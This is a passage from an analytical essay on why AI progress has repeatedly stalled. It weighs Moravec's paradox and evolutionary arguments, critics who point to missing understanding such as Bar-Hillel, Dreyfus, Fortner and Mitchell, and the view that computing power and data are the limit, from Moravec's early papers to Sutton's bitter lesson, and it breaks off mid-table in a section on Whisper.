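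Effort is an unreliable guide to how old a skill is. Most literate adults read without effort, yet Pinker notes that people invented writing only a few times, that modern alphabets seem to descend from one devised around 1700 BC, and that children need laborious lessons to learn it. Evolution has had almost no time to refine reading. Personal computers could recognise printed text by 2000, but programs did not match people at finding every cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Judging by effort would suggest that the two tasks are about equally hard. Judging by age correctly suggests that finding cats is harder, although a printed page is also visually much simpler than a photograph.

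Natural selection could make a skill hard to rebuild in a machine by leaving people unaware of how it works. People recognise faces but cannot explain how, and philosophers call this kind of knowledge tacit. Programmers cannot write out steps that nobody can describe. This became less of an obstacle when engineers began to train neural networks on examples, because the network learns the steps itself.

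In 1991 Moravec listed neural networks among the fads of the 1980s, which produced simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview with him, reports that he considers AI broadly on the path he predicted but admits one important mistake. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people program for each function, but neural networks developed their abilities from data. If he is right, old skills may still be hard because the brain does them so well, but our inability to see how it does them matters much less than it did when Minsky wrote.

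**Reasoning without a body.** Moravec also believed that reasoning works only because much older knowledge of seeing and moving supports it. He gave an early version of this idea in his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980). He observed that nearly all the natural systems with the abilities AI researchers want are large mobile animals, and inferred that mobile robots were the direct path to human-level machines. By 1991 he was predicting that robots would gain the abilities of reptiles by about 2010, learn like small mammals by 2020 and model their surroundings like monkeys by 2030. Between 2030 and 2040, engineers would combine these robots with reasoning programs, which could not handle raw camera data and would need the robot's orderly model of the world.

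In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list of interview questions drafted with AI help, Gwern (2026) notes that language models write, code and reason well but remain physically incompetent, and asks whether this refutes the claim that intelligence needs a body. It does seem to refute the timetable, in which capable robots came first. It also supports Moravec's paradox, since the machines learned to reason before they learned to handle objects. Moravec could reply that language models learned the older knowledge second-hand, from text written by people with bodies. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts the evolutionary story for a related reason, that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that can be learned without the older abilities.

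### What the genome has room for

Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience". Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in December 2024, agrees that old skills are harder to reproduce, but his calculation suggests that evolution cannot have passed down that much experience directly.

A brain stores what it learns largely in the strengths of its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Erdil treats each strength as one neural network parameter, a number that training adjusts.

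| Quantity | Erdil's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nerve cells | about 100 billion |
| Synapses | about 100 trillion |
| Space for one byte per synapse | 100 terabytes |
| Human genome | 3 billion base pairs, or 400 megabytes |
| Firings per synapse | 1 to 100 a second |
| Computation by the whole brain | 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second |
| Waking and sleeping life up to age 30 | about 10^9 seconds |
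| Computation in that time | 10^23 to 10^25 operations |

His genome figure is too low for raw storage. Each base pair is one of four letters and takes two bits, so 3 billion of them fill 750 megabytes. The correction doesn't affect the argument, because storing the synapses would still take more than 100,000 times as much space, and plants, which have no nerves, share a good part of the genome.

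Erdil concludes that the genome can describe only the general layout of the brain, its method of learning and some basic instincts. Evolution searched for good ways to design and train a network, which is different from what engineers do when they train one. Each brain then has to learn from its own experience.

Erdil argues that current AI systems use at least as much computation as a brain does by the age of 30, and far more data. If their learning methods were as efficient as the brain's, they would already be superhuman, so the brain must have better methods for at least some tasks. It does not have this advantage on every task, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately, which no person can do.

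This step assumes that one firing of a synapse is roughly equivalent to one multiplication and addition, though Erdil says the two are not exactly equivalent. If one firing were equivalent to a thousand such operations, the lifetime total would be a thousand times higher. Machines might then lag because they compute less than brains do, even if brains have no better methods.

The genome calculation also has a gap, because it rules out a list of synapse strengths but not a short rule that fixes a great many connections. For example, "Connect each cell to its nearest neighbours in the next layer" takes one line, however many cells there are. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) models evolution as an outer loop that compresses a network's connections into a small genome, and learning as an inner loop that starts from the network the genome produces. The paper argues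 that selection favours animals with as much ability at birth as possible, and that the compression leaves simple circuit patterns that the brain can reuse.

Some behaviour is clearly innate. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) lists mice that react to looming shapes, newly hatched turtles that head for the sea, and human fetuses that recognise face-like shapes. The last case is the most relevant here, because face recognition is a standard example of an old skill that proved hard for machines.

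Erdil allows for instincts, so the disagreement is over how much the genome stores. If evolution mainly improved the way brains learn, machines need better learning methods to catch up. If it also supplied many ready-made circuits, a machine might make up for the missing circuits by training on enough examples, even with a poor learning method.

### Age and value for survival

Erdil thinks age alone does not make a skill hard to reproduce. He expects the brain to have highly refined methods for a task only if two conditions hold.

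- The task is old. Natural selection is slow: even resistance to an antibiotic, which can decide whether a bacterium lives, may take hundreds of generations to become common in a laboratory population. At 25 years a generation, Moravec's 100,000 years of rational thought come to only 4,000 human generations.
- Doing the task better greatly helped the animal to survive and reproduce, so that selection had a strong effect the whole time.

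Perception and movement meet both conditions. General reasoning of the kind that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent.

Erdil added the condition about survival to account for communication. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do, so a skill's age alone would wrongly suggest that communication is hard for machines. He argues that selection did little to improve communication before human culture took off, because an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species does it badly.

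That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Nobody can measure how strongly selection acted on a skill 100 million years ago, so whenever a machine masters an old skill easily, a defender can say selection must have been weak. The example is also poor, because being good at communication usually means knowing what to say to whom, which has little to do with the speed of a data cable.

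An old and valuable skill can also have a simple solution. Mammals' brains have regulated body temperature for many millions of years, and the animals die if that regulation fails. A thermostat does a similar job with a strip of metal. If evolution finds a near-perfect design early, the millions of years that follow add nothing more for an engineer to reproduce.

Erdil recognises this weakness. He answers that current AI's poor performance on some tasks is a reason, though not a decisive one, to think that long optimisation led to much better designs. This is close to circular, because he infers from the failure of machines that evolution found an elaborate design, and then uses that design to explain the failure. To avoid this, someone would have to judge how complicated a skill is without looking at how machines perform, for instance by studying the brain circuits that carry it out.

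### Do differences between people predict automation?

Nobody can observe past selection directly, so Erdil proposes estimating its strength from how much people differ at a task. He argues that strong selection leaves people with similar abilities. Genes do not make one person's metabolism ten times more efficient than another's, but he thinks they could easily make one mathematician ten times more productive than another.

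This would also explain why the paradox surprises people. They judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so they think chess is harder than language, and language is harder than muscle control. Erdil believes muscle control is the hardest of the three and chess the easiest.

Erdil's test compares the typical person at a task with the best people after the same amount of training. The wider the gap, the sooner machines should take over the task. Training has to be equal because a professional pianist and a beginner differ mostly in how much they have practiced. Erdil calls the test one signal among many and says it does not always work well.

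Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the history of AI progress, had already raised a serious objection to this kind of inference, quoted in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Alexander, 2017). She argues that every generation adds harmful mutations that selection removes only slowly, so people will differ in an ability however hard it is to improve. Similarly, breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, even if the machine was hard to design.

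Textbook genetics shows how far the objection applies. In the simplest case, a harmful mutation settles at a frequency of about u/s, where u is the rate at which new copies arise and s is the fraction by which the mutation reduces its carriers' number of offspring. If one gene copy in 100,000 mutates each generation and carriers have 1% fewer offspring, about one copy in 1,000 will carry the mutation. If carriers have 10% fewer offspring, about one in 10,000 will.

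So strong selection does reduce differences between people, as Erdil's argument requires. But once the balance is reached, the formula no longer depends on how long selection has been at work. Variation can therefore be evidence of how much a skill matters for survival, but it is very weak evidence of the skill's age. A skill that depends on thousands of genes can also be damaged by mutations in more places than one that depends on ten, so people could differ widely at a skill because it is complicated. Wide variation would then be a sign of difficulty, the opposite of what the test assumes.

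Alexander was not satisfied with the mutation theory either, because it doesn't explain why the gap between an average person and Einstein should look large compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person. He also considered an explanation closer to Moravec's account of arithmetic. A child whose expensive computer runs only the building game Minecraft could make a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it would be extremely slow. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, using a brain that evolved for other things, and may differ in skill according to how much of the brain's power they manage to use.

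He then raised driving as a problem for that idea. Driving draws on very old abilities, recognising objects and steering around them, yet in 2017 he thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. This suggests people vary a good deal even at an old kind of task. But his worst drivers were drunk people and untrained children, and Erdil's condition about equal training would exclude at least the children.

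The test also doesn't define "sooner." According to Grace, chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. When people differ widely at a task, a machine can overtake the weakest of them early and still need decades to beat the best. A machine may instead look useless for a long time and then pass almost everyone at once if people are nearly equal at the task. A forecaster who uses the test has to specify whether they are predicting when a machine will first be useful or when it will beat the best human.

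### The order Erdil predicted

Erdil combined the evolutionary conditions with the practical question of whether engineers can train a system on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. He used them to predict which kinds of work machines would take over first, in whole or in part, but he did not rank those kinds of work against one another.

| Work | Erdil's reasons | Expected |
|---|---|---|
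| Abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research | New skill, large gaps between researchers, but little good data | Early |
| Software engineering | New skill, large gaps between engineers, plenty of data | Early |
| Novels, music and digital art | No older than language, large gaps between artists, plenty of data | Early |
| Senior management that people can do remotely | Very new skill and huge gaps, but scarce data and legal and social obstacles | Partly, as a strong aid to managers |
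| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | Heavy demands on perception and movement | Late |

A job does not fall in the late group just because it is done in person. Teachers and pharmacists usually work face to face, but Erdil does not think their jobs need complex perception or dexterity.

The broad pattern looks right so far. In spring 2026, Gwern described models that code and reason well but cannot do physical work, which fits the top and bottom of the table. This only modestly supports the evolutionary view, though. Chatbots were already writing code by December 2024, so the direction of progress was partly visible. Someone could also have ranked software ahead of plumbing from the availability of training data alone, without considering evolution.

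The age and data explanations are easier to tell apart where they predict different results, and some of these cases count against age. Vision is much older than language, yet by Erdil's own account programs matched people at identifying objects in photographs in the 2010s, before anyone had built a fluent chatbot. He could answer that this is only a small part of vision. Hearing is also older than language, and the best speech recognisers, trained on very large collections of recordings, now make fewer errors in noise than ordinary listeners do.

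The evolutionary age of a skill also cannot explain why some new skills are harder for AI than others. Chess and Go are both board games with exact rules, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. That same year, Alexander recounts, the best Go program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. A Go program did not beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, until 2016.

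## The view that stalls show a lack of understanding

An explanation older than Moravec's is that a machine falls short because it lacks something that refining its current method cannot supply. Proponents have called the missing thing understanding, common sense or knowledge of the world. If they are right, more work on the same method will bring smaller and smaller gains, and progress will stop below human level until somebody adds what is missing. An early and detailed case for this view came from machine translation.

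### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, believed that in 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, he estimated, the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and spent about $3 million a year. Bar-Hillel (1960) reviewed their results in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*. Researchers had solved many problems quickly, and many felt that a working system was close. He called that feeling an illusion, because they had solved only the simplest problems.

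Bar-Hillel's main argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In his example, a boy named John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen", where "pen" could mean a writing tool or a playpen. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know that a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. He claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to make that choice.

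Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, had argued that a computer could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. He also compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". The two sentences contain the same words, but "pen" needs a different translation in each. A program that checks only which words occur near "pen" will translate it the same way in both and get one wrong, however good its statistics about neighbouring words are.

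This is about as strong as evidence for a missing ingredient gets, since it doesn't depend on disappointing results. But it applies to only one method. A program that also takes word order into account receives different inputs for the two sentences, and could learn from examples which kind of pen is found in an inkstand.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why they could not give the machine the knowledge it lacked. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", and that people know an endless number of facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People work out such facts when they need them rather than storing them. Bar-Hillel conceded that a machine might make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

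That concession weakens his conclusion. He wrote in the main text that high-quality automatic translation was unattainable "altogether", but the appendix mostly supports the weaker claim that it was unattainable in the foreseeable future. The example of the chairs shows that nobody can write out everything people know, but a machine could still pick up enough of it in some other way, as language models later did from large amounts of text.

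He also warned against what earlier researchers had called the 80% fallacy. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions, because many of the words have several translations. If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, 81 versions (3^4) remain. The job looks nearly done because the program has eliminated more than 99% of the possibilities, but a fifth of the words are still undecided and a random guess would be right once in 81 tries. Bar-Hillel thought the methods of 1960 left at least five or six words open, which at three options each means 243 to 729 versions.

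He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few per cent to stay out of reach whatever anyone did. Forecasters should distinguish these two claims, even though the early results would look the same either way. If the remaining work only takes a lot of effort, progress will be slow but can continue to the end, whereas the stall will be permanent if no method can do part of it.

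Bar-Hillel accepted that sentences like the one about the pen might be rare, and that some articles might contain none. So a program without knowledge of the world could still get a high average score. He considered this dangerous, because a smooth translation with errors in 5% of its sentences gives the reader few clues about which sentences are wrong. He recommended that machines and human editors work together.

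### Early success and the distance that remains

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) extended the criticism to the rest of AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the American research institute RAND. He found the same pattern of quick success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving and translation. Pattern recognition had no easy early successes, and Dreyfus thought further progress in the other three areas depended on it. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960, the chess program he had written with two colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

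Two researchers had defined progress in AI as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus objected that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. He asked whether AI was on a continuous path that gets steadily harder, like acceleration toward the speed of light, or faced a discontinuity, like the man at the top of the tree.

Dreyfus had reasons besides the poor results to believe there was a break. When chess players thought aloud, they first noticed something promising, such as an undefended rook, and only then counted out possible moves, while programs could only count out moves. People can also tell what is essential in a problem, and they can leave a word or a situation ambiguous until they need to settle it. Dreyfus argued that digital computers could do none of this, and he sorted mental activities by how much each depends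 on these abilities.

| Kind of activity | Examples | Dreyfus's forecast for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Association without regard to meaning | Word-by-word translation, mazes solved by trial and error | Possible |
| Simple formal systems | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Possible |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go, proofs in harder parts of mathematics | Possible only to a small extent |
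| Activities without exact rules | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising distorted patterns | Out of reach |

The forecasts in the last two rows failed. Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by counting out possible moves, which Dreyfus had thought insufficient. Neural networks now recognise objects in photographs and speech against background noise. Dreyfus had allowed for something like this when he wrote that progress must await "computers of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only existing prototype. He was largely right that handwritten rules were not enough for such tasks, but neural networks run on ordinary digital computers.

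Dreyfus's comparison with the tree still correctly shows that success at the easy part of a problem does not measure how much remains, but failure doesn't measure it either. The man at the top of the tree has learned that climbing will take him no further, but not how long it would take to build a rocket. Astronauts landed on the moon four years after Dreyfus published his paper.

### What "AI-complete" means

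Fanya Montalvo later coined the term "AI-complete" for problems that seem to need the whole of human intelligence. The term was in use by 1987 and was coined by analogy with "NP-complete" in computer science. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly convert every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

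Shapiro's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* calls an area of research AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. The areas it lists include natural language, vision, learning and robotics. Shapiro argues that language qualifies because understanding it takes encyclopedic knowledge and because people can express almost all human knowledge in it. Vision qualifies only if "interpreting" an image is defined broadly enough.

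The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, defines *AI-complete* more loosely, as describing problems whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence, or which are, "in other words, just too hard". Its examples are human-level vision and a human-level ability to understand and speak a language. According to the entry, attempts up to 1993 had failed because these tasks seemed to need so much context and intelligence.

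Under Shapiro's equivalence, a generally intelligent program could do the task, and a program that did the task would be generally intelligent. The first claim is easy to accept for any task an educated adult can do. The second is controversial, and nobody has proved it for translation or vision in the way that computer scientists prove a problem NP-complete.

Such a proof might build on Bar-Hillel's pen example. For any open question in mathematics, one could write a story in which "pen" means a playpen if the answer is yes and a writing tool if it is no. A program that translated every such story correctly could answer every such question, which human translators can't do. Perfect translation of every conceivable text would therefore take unlimited intelligence. But people judge a stall against human performance, and this argument doesn't establish how much intelligence a program needs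 to match a professional translator on the texts people want translated.

### Fortner's argument about speech

In *Rest in Peas* (2010), Fortner made the same kind of argument about speech recognition and drew a conclusion about AI as a whole. His argument can be set out in five steps.

1. The accuracy of speech recognition stopped rising in 2001 at 80%, while people reach as much as 98%.
2. More data and faster computers had stopped helping, and when a Carnegie Mellon team looked again in 2006, accuracy had not improved.
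3. Sound does not determine the words. "Recognize speech" can sound exactly like "wreck a nice beach". Word statistics can't fill the gap, because by one estimate there are 10^570 possible sentences, and Google's largest collection of text had only a trillion words.
4. Attempts to give computers grammar and meaning had also fallen short.
5. Speech recognition therefore needs artificial intelligence first. But people had expected speech to lead to artificial intelligence, as Alan Turing did when he suggested in 1950 that researchers teach a machine to understand and speak English. If each has to come before the other, the road is blocked.

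The flat line at 80% was already wrong in 2010, because the best research systems had passed that level on phone calls by 2004. Fortner also dated NIST's last test of conversational speech to 2002, two years too early, so he missed most of that improvement.

More data and computing power did help. Baker and colleagues reported in 2007 that accuracy was still rising with more recordings. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) is sympathetic to the view that machines lack understanding. She still credits huge datasets, fast parallel chips and new training methods for deep learning's success in speech recognition and other tasks. Fortner could fairly reply that the new methods were needed too.

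Fortner was right that sound alone can leave the words ambiguous, which is why speech recognisers had long used a language model. But Wegmann and Gillick's experiment with a very crude language model showed that this does not mean recognisers need understanding. The number of possible sentences matters less than Fortner thought, because a recogniser can score a new sentence by its parts. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 10^570 or more possible sentences if they are long enough, but only 25 million possible pairs of neighbouring words.

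Fortner's account of grammar and meaning was fair for its time. He quotes a Cambridge professor who said that programs analysing the grammar of ordinary text were about 80% right. Microsoft had built MindNet to find a word's intended meaning by tracing links between dictionary definitions. Given "The driver struck the ball", it took "driver" to mean a golf club, because the definition of golf mentions a ball. Fortner pointed out that the sentence might describe a car crashing into a party. This is the same problem as Bar-Hillel's pen example, and Microsoft shelved the project in 2005 without solving it.

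The conclusion was wrong in two ways. Speech recognisers matched professional transcribers on phone calls by 2017 without general intelligence, and the chatbots that followed learned language from text, so they did not depend on speech recognition.

Some readers objected at the time. On the economics blog EconLog (2010), a commenter relayed a reply that speech recognition was still progressing. *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, in the trade magazine Speech Technology, called the essay poorly informed and compared it to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners cannot take people to the moon. The comparison was meant to show that missing the final goal proves little about the health of a field. Dreyfus had earlier used the moon to argue that small successes prove little about the final goal.

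### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote her paper after carmakers and journalists had wrongly predicted self-driving cars for 2020. She blames such predictions on four mistakes.

The first mistake Mitchell identifies is to treat success at a narrow task as a step along a continuum toward general intelligence. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, called this the first-step fallacy, a name he took from Bar-Hillel. Another is to assume that whatever people find easy will be easy for machines, the mistake Moravec's paradox describes. Mitchell also rejects the assumption that intelligence is entirely in the brain and could exist without a body or emotions.

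The remaining fallacy Mitchell describes concerns the names researchers give to programs and tests. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that those parts understood. He proposed calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. Mitchell makes a similar complaint about benchmarks. By 2021 machines had outscored people on tests with names like "reading comprehension", but many of these tests allowed shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the training data that lead to the right answer for the wrong reason.

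When a stall ends, defenders of the view can therefore reply that the machine reached human level on the test without gaining the ability the test is named after. This reply is sometimes correct, but if defenders take low scores as evidence of a lack of understanding and dismiss high scores as the result of a shortcut, no score can count against their view.

Mitchell expects a machine that has really learned something to be able to use it in different contexts, which researchers can test with problems unlike those in the training data. QuartzNet, the recogniser that did well on clean speech but badly in noise, clearly fails such a test. Parakeet's success in noise is harder to interpret, because the best recognisers had plenty of noisy speech in their training.

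Mitchell thinks the missing ingredient is common sense, which includes infants' basic knowledge of space, time, causes, objects and other people, and the ability to form abstract concepts and draw analogies. She wrote that nobody yet knew how to give these to machines. But she called it an open debate whether larger networks and more data would produce understanding or something more fundamental was missing.

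Her examples show how much the list of hard tasks had changed since 1960. Bar-Hillel chose translation as his example because it needs knowledge of the world. Mitchell lists translation between hundreds of languages with chess and Go among the tasks that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Her hard tasks included holding a conversation, which chatbots were doing with millions of people within two years. She also expected AI's cycle of enthusiasm and collapse to continue. She gave no date for the next collapse, and none had come by December 2026.

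### Missing ingredients named around 2025

More recent critics make the argument about large language models, most often naming three abilities that they think scaling up the models will not produce.

- Continual learning: a language model learns during training and then stops, while people go on learning from experience.
- Data efficiency: people can learn a concept from a few examples, and machines often need thousands. AlphaStar, a program by Google DeepMind for the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 games between people. At ten minutes a game, that is more than 18 years of play without a break.
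- Generalization: models do much worse than people on problems that are poorly represented in their training data.

Some critics add planning at several levels of detail, learning from video, and reliability.

The case is strongest for continual learning, because it resembles Bar-Hillel's argument about the inkstand. If a model's parameters stay fixed after training, a longer training run produces a better model but doesn't let it keep learning. That requires an addition, although a good system for keeping notes could be enough. Data efficiency and generalization are matters of degree. Machines are worse at both than people, but that alone doesn't show that improvement will stop before they catch up.

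These critics have made several predictions that people can check.

- General intelligence is very unlikely within five to ten years of about 2025, so before 2030 and probably before 2035. After that, the critics who say this consider it impossible to guess whether it will take 30 years or 120.
- Language models are approaching a limit below general intelligence, and the new idea or ideas needed to pass it will probably arrive in the 2030s. Several people who broadly agreed with this picture in 2025 gave it a probability of between 60% and 80%.
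- Further training by trial and error will turn language models into reliable tools for fixed kinds of task. They will fail when moved outside those tasks, and will not generalize far beyond fields where answers are easy to check.

Success in mathematics or programming is weak evidence for or against the last prediction, because a computer can check many of the answers in both fields. A better test would be work such as running a project or choosing a research question, where it may take months to find out whether a decision was good.

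People who agree about what current models lack can still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. One reply in 2025 compared a language model to a genius with severe amnesia who cannot stay on task. The writer accepted that such a person would be almost useless, but thought engineers could add memory and self-control to existing models, and so expected human-level AI fairly soon.

Others doubt that progress depends on single ingredients. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 21 separate innovations cut the training time by a factor of 15. If the innovations had contributed equally, each would have made training only about 14% faster. This is good evidence that small improvements add up to large savings in computing time, but the contest measured how fast a model reached a fixed level of performance and did not require the model to learn anything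 after training.

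## The view that stalls come from too little computing power and data

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign that computers lacked some ability of the human mind. A more mundane explanation is that the computers were too slow and had too little data to learn from. People who hold this view expect progress on many stalled tasks to resume once computing power and data get cheaper, even if no one has worked out what understanding is.

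### A million times too slow

Hans Moravec made the case for computing power at Stanford in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), twelve years before he described the paradox that now carries his name. He compared human eyesight with the PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories. By his estimate, the eye takes in ten images a second, and the visual cortex has room for about a thousand layers that each perform one simple operation, such as picking out edges. That makes 10,000 operations a second, each on an image of a million points. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow, or about 100,000 times too slow if it could skip some operations on parts of the image.

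Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared AI to early aviation. A designer with a weak engine must get nearly everything right before the first flight, while a strong engine gets even a clumsy aeroplane into the air, and its builders can then improve it. He wrote, "With enough power anything will fly." He thought the shortage of computing power made AI researchers spend years looking for shortcuts that might not exist. He added that computers had disappointed most at seeing, hearing and common sense, which people do most naturally. If the brain devotes the most machinery to these tasks, slow hardware would matter most on them.

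John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power. He called Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false". By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 should be able to process one picture as fully as a person does in a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, or about 44 hours. McCarthy argued that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he could have demonstrated the method if he knew it.

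This reply works well against the claim that the methods existed and only needed faster machines, but it is weaker against Moravec's other point, that researchers find methods by trying things out. At 44 hours a picture, a researcher could test an idea on about 200 pictures a year. A program that had to learn from a million pictures would need about 5,000 years to go through them once. McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase.

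Moravec never accepted that machine perception was held back mainly by a lack of ideas. In *Ripples and Puddles* he granted that missing concepts might seem a plausible explanation for weak reasoning, but he called that explanation "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Computers improved enormously after 1960, but Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs had hardly benefited, so a shortage of computing power could still explain thirty years of disappointment. He measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

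| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Approximate cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good part of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $500,000 | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1994 | not specified | not specified | 30 MIPS |
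| 1998 | not specified | not specified | 500 MIPS |

By Moravec's count, overall computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990. AI laboratories had little money and a growing number of researchers, so they used the gains to buy cheaper machines for more people. Chess was the main exception, because computer companies lent chess projects their best machines for the publicity. Deep Blue's special chips gave it the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when it played chess, about 6,000 times what an ordinary AI program had a year later. Unequal access to computing power may therefore partly explain the contrast between chess and speech recognition in the 1990s.

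Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate the whole brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, 30 times that of Deep Blue. He thought this was consistent with Deep Blue's near-even match against Kasparov, who could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the chess result is poor evidence for the estimate.

The economist Robin Hanson raised two better objections in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). First, if the typical researcher's computer sets the pace of progress, a funder could speed up AI by firing nearly everyone and buying supercomputers for the rest. Second, Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech, because they expected slow machines to hold them back. These researchers had instead chosen tasks that they thought depended on how much a program knows.

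Moravec answered the first objection with a small model. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary computers have enough computing power for human-level AI after 20 years. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and gives each a $10 million machine, they have enough power after 14 years, but ten people cannot do enough trial and error in that time. He still called computer power "the pacing factor". His answer implies that progress is limited by how many experiments people can run, which depends on the researchers as well as their machines.

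### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, applies the argument to the choice of method. He sees a recurring pattern across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and eventually a more general method that can use far more computation overtakes theirs. He names two such methods, learning and search, which means trying out many possibilities.

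In chess, many researchers tried to program human understanding of the game and were dismayed when Deep Blue won through massive search. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, although the winning approach also learned to judge positions by playing against itself. In speech recognition, some entrants to a DARPA contest in the 1970s programmed in what they knew about words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. They lost to entrants who used hidden Markov models, which relied on statistics and much more computation.

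Speech is an awkward example for Sutton, though. The hidden Markov model won as the general method, but thirty years later its false assumption about sound was holding the field back, and more computation did not remove it. Sutton could reply that the assumption was a human idea about speech that engineers had built in, and deep learning did win by building in less. But somebody still had to develop the replacement. Microsoft's 2011 network roughly matched an older system trained on more than six times as many hours of phone calls, so in that comparison the better method helped about as much as a sixfold increase in data.

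Sutton credits the breakthroughs both to cheaper computation and to the discovery of a way to use it. He also notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image. People chose that design because of what they know about images. The general method won in all his examples, so they don't show how often the pattern fails. They are better evidence that cheap computation makes new methods workable than that old methods merely need more of it.

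### Learning what nobody can write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He called such knowledge tacit, and recognising a face is the usual example. Tacit knowledge causes a problem for automation because a programmer cannot write rules for a skill that nobody can put into words. The economist David Autor named this problem Polanyi's paradox in 2014.

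Learning from examples avoids the need to write rules by hand, but only if the examples exist. A speech recogniser, for instance, needs recordings with transcripts. Progress on tacit skills should therefore stall for as long as programmers write the rules, and pick up once there are enough examples and computers fast enough to learn from them.

Moravec's account of programs that read printed text fits this view well. At the end of the 1980s, these programs ran on computers of about 10 MIPS and relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers exceeded 100 MIPS, and by 1998 the best programs learned everything from examples. Examples could be hard to get. For Sphinx II, a speech recogniser of 1992, researchers at Carnegie Mellon collected hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers.

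Forecasters have gone wrong by overlooking the progress that more computing power and data can bring. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) quotes an influential 2013 study of jobs at risk from computers, which was based on the assumption that computers could do only what a programmer had specified in advance. Deep learning proved that assumption wrong within a decade.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper on Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, directly tests what training data contributes. Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet and used a standard network design so that the results would reflect the data. They then trained a medium-sized version on different amounts of data. They measured its word error rate in English and how well it translated foreign speech into English,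 scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the output matched a human translation.

| Hours of recordings | Word error rate in English | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
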